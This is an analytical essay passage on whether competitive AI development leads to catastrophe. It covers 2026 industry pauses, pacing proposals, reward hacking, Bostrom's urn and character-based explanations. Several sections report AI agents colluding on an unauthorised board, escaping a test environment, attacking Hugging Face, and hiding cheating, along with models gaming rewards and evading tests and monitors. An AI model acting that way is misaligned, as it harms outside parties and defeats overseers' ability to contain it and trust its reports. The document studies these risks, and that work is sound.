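Some of the pressure for restraint came from employees of frontier developers, who signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes it as a call to prepare to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. According to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, including 267 whose names were withheld from the public. Some of them may have feared for their jobs. The list cannot show what the typical employee thinks, because people who favour a slowdown had more reason to sign.

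Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill all humans. An NDTV report that month said he left before his equity had vested, which would make his warning more credible than one that cost him nothing. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credits the resignation with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream. Like Joseph Rotblat, who left the atomic bomb project, Coxon chose to leave rather than continue, and the work went on without him.

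Senior staff at the companies that stayed in the race also had doubts. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had shared safety standards.

On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's so they could check whether it kept its commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei took only the first step without waiting for anyone else. He compared this access to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they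 oversee. He also wrote that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because he thought the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

The six-week delay in November was also a change of position for Anthropic. In June, the company had argued that a pause by one laboratory would change who led the field without creating the wider deliberation that was needed (Quartz, 2026). It said a credible slowdown would require several leading laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. The November delay didn't meet those conditions, though it was also much less than a full stop.

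Altman agreed with Amodei within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* also quotes Elon Musk's reply, "Dario is right", and reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported a slower pace. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors but wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster, and said that a handful of companies must not control it. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), however, reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models.

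Some of this support required little sacrifice. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Anthropic was a major customer for Musk's data centres, so he had a business reason to be friendly. On the same day, Altman told Fortune that listing OpenAI on the stock market in 2026 would be "ill-advised" because of concerns about AI safety. But OpenAI's finance chief had already told employees that a listing might come as early as 2027, so Altman may not have been postponing anything.

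Amodei's motives also attracted suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading and preparing to sell shares when it called for a slower race. A leader can gain from a common speed limit because it makes overtaking harder. This is a good reason to let somebody else set the limit, but it does not show that the limit is a bad idea.

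### What governments did

Antitrust law was an obstacle for companies that wanted to slow down together. It forbids many agreements between competitors to restrict what they produce, since such agreements normally raise prices. Amodei therefore thought some forms of coordination would need government support. Altman replied that companies could make their own work safer without waiting for an antitrust exemption or a new law. He is right about measures a company can take alone, such as admitting evaluators, but a promise by rivals to limit the speed of their models is much closer to what antitrust law prohibits.

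Governments did not quickly support a slowdown. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected one, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep American dominance. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei's plan combined cooperation with continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's argument that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly.

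On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, and he asked for legislation requiring risk assessments, audits, evaluators and limits on speed.

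The evaluators' first months suggest why he wanted a law. thezvi reports that the companies have let them in but not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator working inside a company by invitation can report a broken promise but cannot make the company keep it.

The record up to December 2026 therefore considerably supports premise 2. No court or regulator ordered any of the pauses in the table. Outside pressure still had some influence, since the attack on Hugging Face harmed another company and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any of them might sue or stop buying OpenAI's products. This pressure depends on victims noticing what happened, so it is more reliable after an accident than before one.

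### Conscience or competition

Someone who thinks competition overrides conscience can point to Anthropic's abandoned pledge, OpenAI's clause on rivals and the 14-day wait. On this reading, the pauses were only for repairs. OpenAI could hardly go on training models in an environment they kept escaping, and it resumed as soon as it had fixed the flaws that let them out.

The pauses are also evidence that a company can stop. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI delayed research, which the company said hurt its competitive position. Anthropic put off its next model although no accident had forced it to. Amodei writes that his company has given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead at many points. If competitive pressure always decided what companies did, a company with a lead would never give up any of it for security.

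Both readings fit the facts if we distinguish limits by how far they set a company back. The companies have accepted limits that delayed them by days or weeks. They have been much less willing to accept limits that could make them fall behind their rivals, unless those rivals accept the same ones. Developers in the middle range of the invented game behave the same way. This supports a weaker version of premise 3, in which moral constraints survive competition only if they don't put a developer at too great a disadvantage.

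Whether the limits developers can sustain are enough depends on how much time safety work needs. In September, Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels would greatly reduce the risk. A six-week delay is less than an eighth of a year. Several such delays could add up, but only if competitors did not use them to catch up and force a faster pace later.

Circumstances in 2026 were also fairly favourable to restraint. Alberto judges that two American companies dominated the frontier and that China was far behind. If he is right, Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down with less fear than companies in a crowded race. Their behaviour that year is weak evidence of what either would do if it were six months behind, when the race models predict the greatest recklessness.

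Neither company has faced the hardest decision, which would be to stop for good. Amodei calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would discover it had been wrong. Even honest people may need a great deal of evidence to reach that conclusion if they have spent years on a project and their wealth depends on it.

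Almost everything known about the motives behind these decisions comes from the companies themselves. An executive could give the same public explanation for delaying a model whether the motive was conscience, fear of lawsuits or a wish to impress regulators. The public also hears mainly about the pauses that companies announce, and rarely about internal proposals to pause that failed. Documents never meant for publication would be better evidence, as the early emails between Altman and Musk were for the founding of OpenAI.

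## Whether the danger lies in the technology itself

A developer's restraint matters only if what it is building is dangerous. Many people think that no technology is dangerous in itself and that only its users do harm. The American National Rifle Association expresses this view in the slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people". *On Guns and other Devices* contrasts it with the opposite view, that a society where guns circulate freely differs from one that controls them strictly. If AI is neutral in the way the slogan implies guns are, a catastrophe would have to begin with somebody's bad or careless use of it.

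Most philosophers of technology reject the view that technology is neutral, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Heyndels finds that few have defended it explicitly. Joseph Pitt, an American philosopher, did so in a 2014 article named after the slogan. Pitt thinks of values as what motivates people to act. Every design decision involves the engineers' values, but he argues that those values stay with the engineers and can't be found by examining the finished object, such as the steel and concrete of a bridge.

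He chose bridges because of a famous example in Langdon Winner's 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*. Winner wrote that the planner Robert Moses had built low bridges over the roads to Long Island's beaches so that buses, and the poor and black people who relied on them, could not get through. Historians dispute this story. Winner's tomato harvester example is stronger because it doesn't depend on secret intentions. Researchers in California developed a machine that only large farms could afford, and by Winner's account the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, though nobody had plotted to ruin the small growers. Winner also argued that some technologies need a particular kind of social order, whoever owns them.

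Pitt could accept the facts about the harvester and still deny that the machine contained any values. But premise 4, that AI built in haste and without moral limits leads to catastrophe, requires only that some machines make certain results more likely, even when nobody wants those results. An article from IEET, a technology think tank, makes this point about guns, which make it much more likely that people will be killed in a particular way. It adds that the idea of neutral technology comforts inventors because it seems to free them from responsibility for what they create.

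### A knife, a nuclear weapon and an AI agent

A knife is a fairly neutral technology. A cook and a murderer can use the same one, and it does nothing while it lies in a drawer. It can hurt only people within reach, which limits the damage one bad owner can do.

A nuclear weapon has few uses besides killing people and threatening to kill them. The American and Soviet governments tried using nuclear explosions for digging and mining, but both gave up. Winner thought the bomb also requires a rigid chain of command, because no society could safely let many people decide when to use it. Even if everyone in that chain is decent, a false alarm could leave an officer with minutes to decide whether an attack has begun. The weapon therefore creates dangers that a knife does not, although somebody still has to order its use.

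An AI agent differs from both because its user chooses the goal and the agent chooses the steps. A user might ask for a higher score on a test, and the agent might break into another company's computers to get it. In that case nobody decided to attack the company. Pitt could correctly reply that people trained the agent and gave it network access, and they may be responsible for the attack. But the slogan suggests that we can prevent harm by keeping technology away from people who want to do harm, and nobody in this case wanted to harm the company.

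Philosophers disagree about whether such systems are genuine agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Christian List's view that an AI system could count as one if that is the best way to interpret its behaviour. Sven Nyholm instead sees such systems as tools or collaborators that people direct. This disagreement matters less for the risk than for whom we should blame, because the company's computers are just as damaged either way.

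### How well-meaning builders could fail

The argument that the danger lies in the technology itself starts from the fact that developers do not write a modern AI model's behaviour line by line. In Mounk's interview *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that AI is grown rather than built. Engineers understand the process that adjusts a model's trillions of internal numbers, but not how those numbers produce what the model does. If the model threatens a user, they can't find the faulty line of code and correct it.

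In reinforcement learning, developers use rewards to represent what they want. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe two ways this can fail. Capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. And even when a system does exactly what its trainers wanted, they usually don't know why, because many different goals could produce the same behaviour during training. Those goals might lead to very different behaviour in situations the training did not cover.

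Paul Christiano, who helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In the text from Christiano and Wiblin, he called the available fixes "promising but partial".

In an invented example, a model earns 1 point for appearing to complete a task, but loses 1 point instead if its trainers catch it cheating. Honest work succeeds 30 percent of the time, so it earns 0.3 points on average. Cheating always appears to succeed unless the trainers catch it. They catch crude cheating 80 percent of the time, so it earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average. They catch careful cheating only 20 percent of the time, so it earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Training will then reduce crude cheating and encourage careful cheating, although the trainers meant to encourage honesty.

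If the trainers catch a share *d* of careful cheating, the cheating earns 1 − 2*d*. Honest work earns more only when *d* is above 35 percent. If the task is impossible, honest work earns nothing, so the trainers have to catch more than half of the cheating to make honesty the better option. Better detection can solve the problem, as long as it improves at least as fast as the model's ability to hide its cheating.

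### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the technology explanation furthest in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training will give a superintelligence aims that nobody chose, because it selects for behaviour and can produce strange preferences. They compare this with human evolution, which favoured people who had many children but produced people who enjoy sweeteners and use contraception. In their view, almost any aim is easier to achieve with more energy and raw materials and without human interference. A superintelligence could take what it needed, and people would not survive to correct their mistake.

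According to this argument, anyone who used present methods would get the same result, whatever their character. The claim is slightly weaker than the book's title suggests, since Soares tells Mounk only that everyone's death is "the most likely outcome".

The step from strange aims to fatal ones is the most doubtful. Developers have trained models that mostly behave as people want, and a superintelligence with slightly wrong aims might still leave room for humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good behaviour from a weak system is little evidence of how a system that no longer needs our approval would behave, though nobody can test this safely. Rendall and colleagues cite Rose Hadshar, who concluded in a 2023 review of the evidence that it is hard to be extremely confident either that AI seeking power poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

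If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, premise 4 is true, but haste is not the main reason. A careful developer using present methods would also cause the catastrophe, only later. Delay would prevent it only if researchers used the extra time to find a different method, or if governments used it to ban superintelligence.

### Bostrom's urn

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) applies a similar idea to technology in general. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are technologies with mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball yet, but they cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and they cannot reliably tell its colour beforehand.

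Bostrom's main example is an imaginary world in which anyone could make a nuclear explosion at home from common materials. Cities there would not last long even if nearly everyone were kind, because one person in a million would be enough to destroy them. Physicists in the 1930s did not know that making a nuclear explosion this easily was impossible.

Even a small risk from each invention adds up. If each major invention has a one in a thousand chance of being a black ball, the chance of drawing at least one in 500 inventions is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 percent. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it could be zero. Inventions are also separate draws in the urn analogy, but some inventions protect people against others.

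Bostrom's phrase "by default" refers to a world in which governments cannot reliably prevent small groups from doing terrible things, countries cannot reliably cooperate, and people have many different motives. Changing those conditions could make a black ball survivable. He considers very effective policing and stronger global government, and acknowledges that both could enable tyranny. Homemade nuclear weapons would therefore be dangerous because of both their physics and the society that discovered them.

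Misaligned AI resembles one kind of "black ball" that Nick Bostrom describes, a technology with a hidden danger that its inventors do not suspect. Before the first atomic test, some scientists at Los Alamos worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculation and found that it would not. AI researchers have no comparable theory for calculating what aims a new model will have.

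### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test of their hacking abilities. They communicated secretly before breaking out of OpenAI's test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Christiano and Wiblin write that the agents took over the computer cluster running their own evaluation. According to the Breakthrough Journal, a magazine whose writers generally favour technological progress, the agents also violated instructions and covered up their cheating.

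METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. MeteoWeb's *Il rischio di un controllo da parte dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) also gives a figure of about 700, which it takes from a news agency.

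METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. They were apparently not trying to harm Hugging Face, which happened to be in the way. This fits what one would expect from systems trained to get high scores. However, these aims are inferred from the agents' messages and recorded reasoning, and a model's written reasons may not match what produces its behaviour.

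Several human decisions made the attack possible. The Breakthrough Journal notes that the agents faced impossible tasks, had almost unlimited computing budgets and worked in a poorly secured environment. OpenAI had also deliberately switched off safeguards that it uses in its commercial products. There can be a good reason to do this, since testers need to see a model without restrictions to learn the most dangerous thing it can do, but it makes securing the test environment more important. During earlier training, undetected cheating had earned rewards, which taught the models both to cheat and to hide it.

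A more careful company would probably have built a stronger environment, and the attack might then have failed, but the agents might still have tried. OpenAI's later pauses more clearly fixed the weak environment than the agents' tendency to attempt such attacks.

Commentators draw different conclusions from the attack. Christiano thinks it followed nearly the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take full control. The Breakthrough Journal sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and compares such tests to flights in which pilots push a prototype aircraft until something breaks. Both agree that training had rewarded the behaviour. They disagree about whether more capable agents would go much further, and one attack is not enough evidence to settle the question.

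### From haste to catastrophe

Premise 4 requires a path from hurried development to catastrophe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide such paths into stages: something goes wrong, it affects the world outside the laboratory, the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, and, for the most extreme outcomes, they also fail to recover. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each stage needs its own evidence, so proof that AI can cause serious damage is not proof that it can cause extinction.

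Haste could make the first failure more likely by reducing testing. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time and money for alignment research. Tests are already hard to trust, because frontier models can often detect them and sometimes behave differently as a result. Checking whether a good result is genuine takes extra time, so a developer in a hurry is tempted to skip it.

Rushing also makes AI systems harder to contain. Competition encourages programmers to loosen restrictions, since each limit on what an agent may do makes it slower or less useful. Skilled engineers need weeks to build a secure test environment, and a deadline gives them a reason to accept one that looks good enough.

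Earlier deployment would then help the harm spread. A flaw that testers would have found in a few copies could reach millions of users, some of them in banks, hospitals and power companies. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if many essential institutions depend on the same models, they may fail at the same time. By the time anyone noticed the flaw, switching the system off might be expensive or dangerous.

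Finally, Rendall and colleagues think racing promotes secrecy, which prevents an informed public debate, and makes it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. If one country discovered why its models were deceiving their trainers, its rival might continue to train models with the same fault. Rendall and colleagues would like the two countries to do this research together, so that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to align it.

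An invented example shows how these effects multiply. Four barriers stand between a faulty system and a catastrophe: testing, containment, monitoring after release, and emergency response. If each fails 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four fail one time in 10,000. If haste doubles each barrier's chance of failing, all four fail one time in 625, or 16 times as often.

Assuming that the barriers are independent is probably too optimistic. One deadline can weaken all of them, and a model that can deceive its testers may also deceive the program that monitors it. If there is a 5 percent chance of a single fault that defeats every barrier, the risk is at least 5 percent, however good each barrier is.

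A developer that hurries may also be unable to slow down later. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's worry that the leading laboratories' security is too weak. If a company built a very powerful system and delayed its release for safety reasons, someone might steal it. The company's earlier neglect of security would then give it a reason to hurry. Christiano also doubts that current risk assessment methods would detect trouble in time.

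Haste could lead to catastrophe even without misalignment. A race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A country that felt it was falling behind might even let AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Governments can count missiles more easily than they can measure AI, so two countries might go to war, each expecting to win. The paper also gives reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to attack a rival's AI programme, but also less likely to take precautions.

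Haste can increase the risk by these routes, but that doesn't establish how large the risk is. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them, and a race is likely to widen it. But they warn that there is no agreed way to measure either. People might also start with enough spare capacity for their control to remain adequate for some time.

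### What experts estimate

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. For each risk they felt qualified to judge, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause within five years.

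One of the 24 risks, competitive dynamics, is close to premise 4. The study defines it as a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm from this risk and from two related ones.

| Risk | If organisations and governments carry on as before | If they take practical, cost-effective precautions |
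|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |

The experts therefore do not expect racing to cause a catastrophe by 2030, though they consider it a serious possibility. They also think fairly ordinary precautions would more than halve the danger. These views count against the strict reading of premise 4, on which hurried development makes catastrophe certain, and support the looser one. But the experts' estimates cover only five years, and they answered before the attack on Hugging Face.

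The study's definition of catastrophic harm includes financial losses of over $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths. A market crash could cause such a loss without killing anyone, so some of the 16.6 percent covers events that would not be catastrophes in the sense of premise 4. The percentages also cannot be added, because one disaster might belong to several categories.

Other features of the study may have raised the estimates. Some participants put themselves forward, and people who worry about AI are more likely to do that. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts on a danger tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 percent, although at least one tournament counted only disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people.

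Christiano's estimates are much higher. In the lectures, he said that if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real probability is much lower, because he does not expect development to go as fast as possible. But he thinks the risk would stay exceptionally high even with realistic government action. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three.

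The coin flip applies only to the fastest development and has no date, so it does not contradict the 15 percent. Judging by the two figures, Christiano seems to think speed makes a large difference. He based neither figure on a mathematical model, and told his audience that any number was somebody's subjective opinion. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which gives him unusual access to information about frontier AI, but he was speaking for himself.

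His urgency comes largely from the speed of recent progress. He cited a test of tasks that take freelancers about ten hours each. In a year, the share that AI systems completed acceptably had risen from under 2 percent to about 40 percent. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than people had in the previous decade, and that AI research might be next. If he is right, developers will soon have less time to notice and respond to failures.

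### Reasons to doubt a catastrophe

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because organisations had to restructure before they could benefit. They reject the idea that AI might suddenly escape human control. They expect people to adopt AI especially slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. They argue that a system would have to prove reliable in less important work before a company let it run something critical, and that any tendency to pursue absurd or harmful goals would show up in that earlier work.

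They also think that people can control AI without solving alignment. Engineers already limit what unreliable components can do by restricting their access, monitoring them and adding automatic cut-offs. On races, they argue that regulators have dealt with careless competition in many industries, and that carelessness often fails commercially. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo moved cautiously and expanded, while Cruise lost its California permit after an accident in 2023 and later closed its taxi service. They leave military AI out of their analysis, although regulation may be weakest in competition between states.

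The attack on Hugging Face gives each side some support. The agents harmed another company before any customer had adopted them, so slow adoption offered no protection. But the damage was small, and a better-secured environment might have prevented it, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on ordinary controls. It is harder to know whether such controls would work against systems far better than people at finding weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence alone gives a system that much power, and they expect defenders to have AI too.

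Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has long argued that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because they lack a good model of the physical world and cannot plan well. He also thinks people wrongly assume that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. In his view, humans have that desire because they evolved as social animals, and engineers need not build it into machines. He expects designers to give future systems objectives and guardrails, and safety to improve gradually, as it did with jet engines.

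If LeCun is right about language models, superintelligence may be further away than Christiano fears. The rapid progress of 2026 makes this harder to believe, although success in mathematics does not show that a system understands the physical world. LeCun is right that intelligence does not imply a wish to dominate. But the July agents attacked a company, apparently without any such wish, because access to its systems helped them with something else. The comparison with jet engines works only for failures that leave people alive to learn from them, since engineers made flying safe partly by studying crashes.

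Narayanan and Kapoor have also criticised attempts to put a probability on extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires, but there are no earlier cases of superintelligence, and no tested theory to use instead. Christiano concedes that he knows of no comparable events from which to calculate the risk. But the same lack of evidence makes it impossible to show that the probability is tiny. Rendall and colleagues add that something hard to imagine, as viruses were before modern medicine, is not necessarily improbable.

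An essay in the Breakthrough Journal argues that talk of extinction distracts people from likelier disasters. It discusses a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which tried to rule out ways AI might cause human extinction. RAND excluded nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone. The essay objects that a war that killed hundreds of millions of people would still be unthinkable, so extinction is the wrong standard for judging whether AI is safe. Its greater concern is that governments and criminals will use AI to do harm.

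The essay also calls misalignment an incoherent idea, because people use the word both when a model obeys a request to help with a bioweapon and when it disobeys its instructions. This complaint about loose usage is fair, but it is easily answered by calling the first case misuse and only the second misalignment. The essay makes a stronger point when it observes that every high-profile incident happened in training or testing, not in a released product with reasonable safeguards. That is some evidence that safeguards work on present models, though one test did harm Hugging Face.

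Sienicki and Sienicki agree that extinction needs a separate argument, since people live in many places and some would probably adapt even to a global disaster. The gradual loss of control that *Against racing to AGI* describes would not require anyone to die. It would become a catastrophe only when people could no longer take back the decisions they had handed to AI.

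## Whether the danger lies in human character

Someone of excellent character could still lose control of an AI system that nobody knew how to align. This complicates the view that human character, not the technology, would be to blame for an AI catastrophe. Defenders of that view can reply that a better person would have seen the danger and stopped. Whether that is true depends on which faults of character they mean, and on whether people without those faults would have acted differently in the same position.

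### Four vices

Critics of AI developers mainly accuse them of hubris, recklessness, greed and vanity, which lead to different mistakes.

Hubris is overrating one's own powers. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers' estimates were nearer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The managers trusted their organisation far more than its record justified, so they did not think they were gambling with the crew's lives.

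Recklessness is knowingly taking a serious risk without a good enough reason. A manager who believed the engineers' figure and launched anyway to stay on schedule would have been reckless, but not hubristic.

Greed is wanting more than one's share of money or power. Vanity is an excessive desire for admiration. A vain researcher might give away all the profit as long as people remembered who had built the first superintelligence.

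Evidence can correct hubris if the person listens, but a reckless person already has the evidence. A greedy developer might slow down in return for a share of its rival's profits, while a vain one would still want to come first. In the invented game with two developers, greed and vanity would lower *v*, the value a developer places on its rival's success. Hubris would not change *v* but would lower the developer's estimate of the risk it is taking.

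### Babel and Frankenstein

In the Book of Genesis, the people of Babel build a city and a tower reaching to the heavens, to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered over the earth. God sees that nothing they plan will now be impossible for them, confuses their language and scatters them. Their motives in the text are closer to vanity and fear than to the hubris readers usually see in the story. The builders have no rivals and work together well. The tower never hurts anyone, so the story is a poor model of a technological disaster.

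Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is a better test, because Victor's creature kills several people. Victor works alone, and nobody else is close to making such a creature, so we can't blame a race to build one first. He vainly imagines a new species blessing him as its creator, never asks whether he can look after what he makes, and runs away when the creature opens its eyes.

The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued in his essay *Love Your Monsters* that Victor Frankenstein's real crime was abandoning his creature. Breakthrough Institute's *The Monsters of Bruno Latour* explains that Latour faulted Victor for running away in fright, not for his hubris in creating life. The New Atlantis quotes Latour's lesson that "we must care for our technologies as we do our children". On this reading, a company may build a powerful AI system but must keep watching and correcting it after release.

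In *Love Your Scapegoats*, Hamilton objects that the plot of *Frankenstein* has to change before it can serve as this kind of parable. In his revised version, Frankenstein is only an anxious assistant, and the true creator is his chemistry teacher, who takes great pride in the monster. This describes AI companies better than Latour's version does, because they sell and update their models rather than fleeing from them. A developer could watch over a model carefully and still be too proud of it to switch it off.

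The comparison with children is also weak because a misaligned AI system might have harmful aims from the start, and kindness would not necessarily change them. Physics World points out that Shelley's creature, by contrast, shows no sign of an abnormal brain and blames his crimes on misery, having started out "benevolent and good". Strangers as well as his maker had rejected him. Scientific American uses Latour's reading to criticize Elon Musk, who called AI a grave threat while working on a way to escape to Mars. But Musk later founded an AI company, so neglect is no longer the obvious complaint against him.

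Two later episodes in the novel fit the argument about unchecked ambition more closely. The creature asks Victor for a mate, and Victor begins making one but destroys her unfinished body because he fears that the pair would have children who would endanger humanity. He knows how to finish her, and the creature's threats give him a strong personal reason to do so, but he accepts a moral constraint. The novel's narrator, Robert Walton, is an explorer who has told Victor that the knowledge he seeks would be well worth one man's life. When ice traps his ship, the crew make him promise to turn back if they get free. Walton agrees bitterly, because his crew have limited what he can do without changing his ambition.

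### The case for blaming character

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By later accounts, its captain thought that war might have begun and wanted to fire the torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, calmed him down. If the accounts are right, the two men reacted differently to the same situation, and that difference may have prevented a nuclear war.

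In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that technology now changes too fast and too unpredictably for fixed moral rules to cover every case, so people need good habits of judgement. Drawing on Aristotle, Confucius and Buddhist thinkers, she lists 12 "technomoral" virtues, including honesty, self-control, humility, courage and care. She defines humility, a direct remedy for hubris, as recognising how little we can know about a technology's effects and how far they may escape our control.

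Vallor thinks people acquire virtues through practice and from those around them, much as they learn to play an instrument. Schools, professions and companies would have to help teach them, and a company that punished staff for raising doubts would be training them in the opposite habits. This makes her account more realistic than a simple appeal to be good, but it also means that character is partly a product of circumstances. Good judgement may also take decades to form, while frontier developers release new models every few months.

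Pope Leo XIV also connected technology with character in *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of Church teaching) that he presented on 25 May 2026. The Tablet's *'The human person risks being reduced to a cog in a machine'* quotes his view that technology is not inherently evil but is "never neutral", because it takes on the characteristics of the people who design, fund, regulate and use it. Joseph Pitt, who defends the neutrality of technology, would reply that only the people have these characteristics. But an investor who wants quick returns can influence how much testing a model receives.

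Leo's list includes financiers and regulators, so he isn't blaming only engineers. He writes that private companies, some with more resources than many governments, now drive most technological development. He wants AI freed from armed competition, which one virtuous competitor can't achieve. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* quotes him as saying at the presentation that AI "needs to be disarmed". *Magnifica Humanitas*, a summary by the Vatican's Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, says he contrasts Babel with the rebuilding of Jerusalem and calls protecting humanity a shared responsibility.

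Leo's account does not fully explain misalignment. A model trained by honest people can learn to cheat because cheating earned rewards, and it did not get that trait from its makers. Leo could say the cheating reflects their haste or overconfidence, but that would explain why they failed to catch the problem, not why the training produced it.

### Malevolent leaders

Althaus and Baumann, in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, are concerned with a much smaller and more dangerous group. They call people malevolent if they have very high levels of at least some of four traits that psychologists group together as the Dark Tetrad:

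- Machiavellianism: manipulating others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality
- narcissism: an inflated sense of one's importance and a constant need for admiration
- psychopathy: callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt
- sadism: pleasure in other people's pain

People with characters like those of Hitler, Stalin and Mao often want power badly, and may be unusually common among political, military and business leaders. In charge of an AI project, they would be more likely to ignore warning signs, skip precautions and make threats that could escalate a conflict with a rival. In the worst case, a dictator whose AI obeyed every order could make his rule permanent. Aligning the AI would not prevent this catastrophe, so it is the clearest example of a danger that lies in human character.

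Althaus and Baumann admit that the evidence linking malevolent leaders to most of these dangers is fairly weak. Historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm. Extremist ideologies have plausibly mattered much more than personalities. Where there is no rule of law, people who refuse to murder or betray are also at a disadvantage in struggles for power. But some leaders who rose within autocratic systems, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, governed far less harshly than others. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends work on the problem only sometimes, because the organisation knows of fewer promising opportunities there than in its top priorities.

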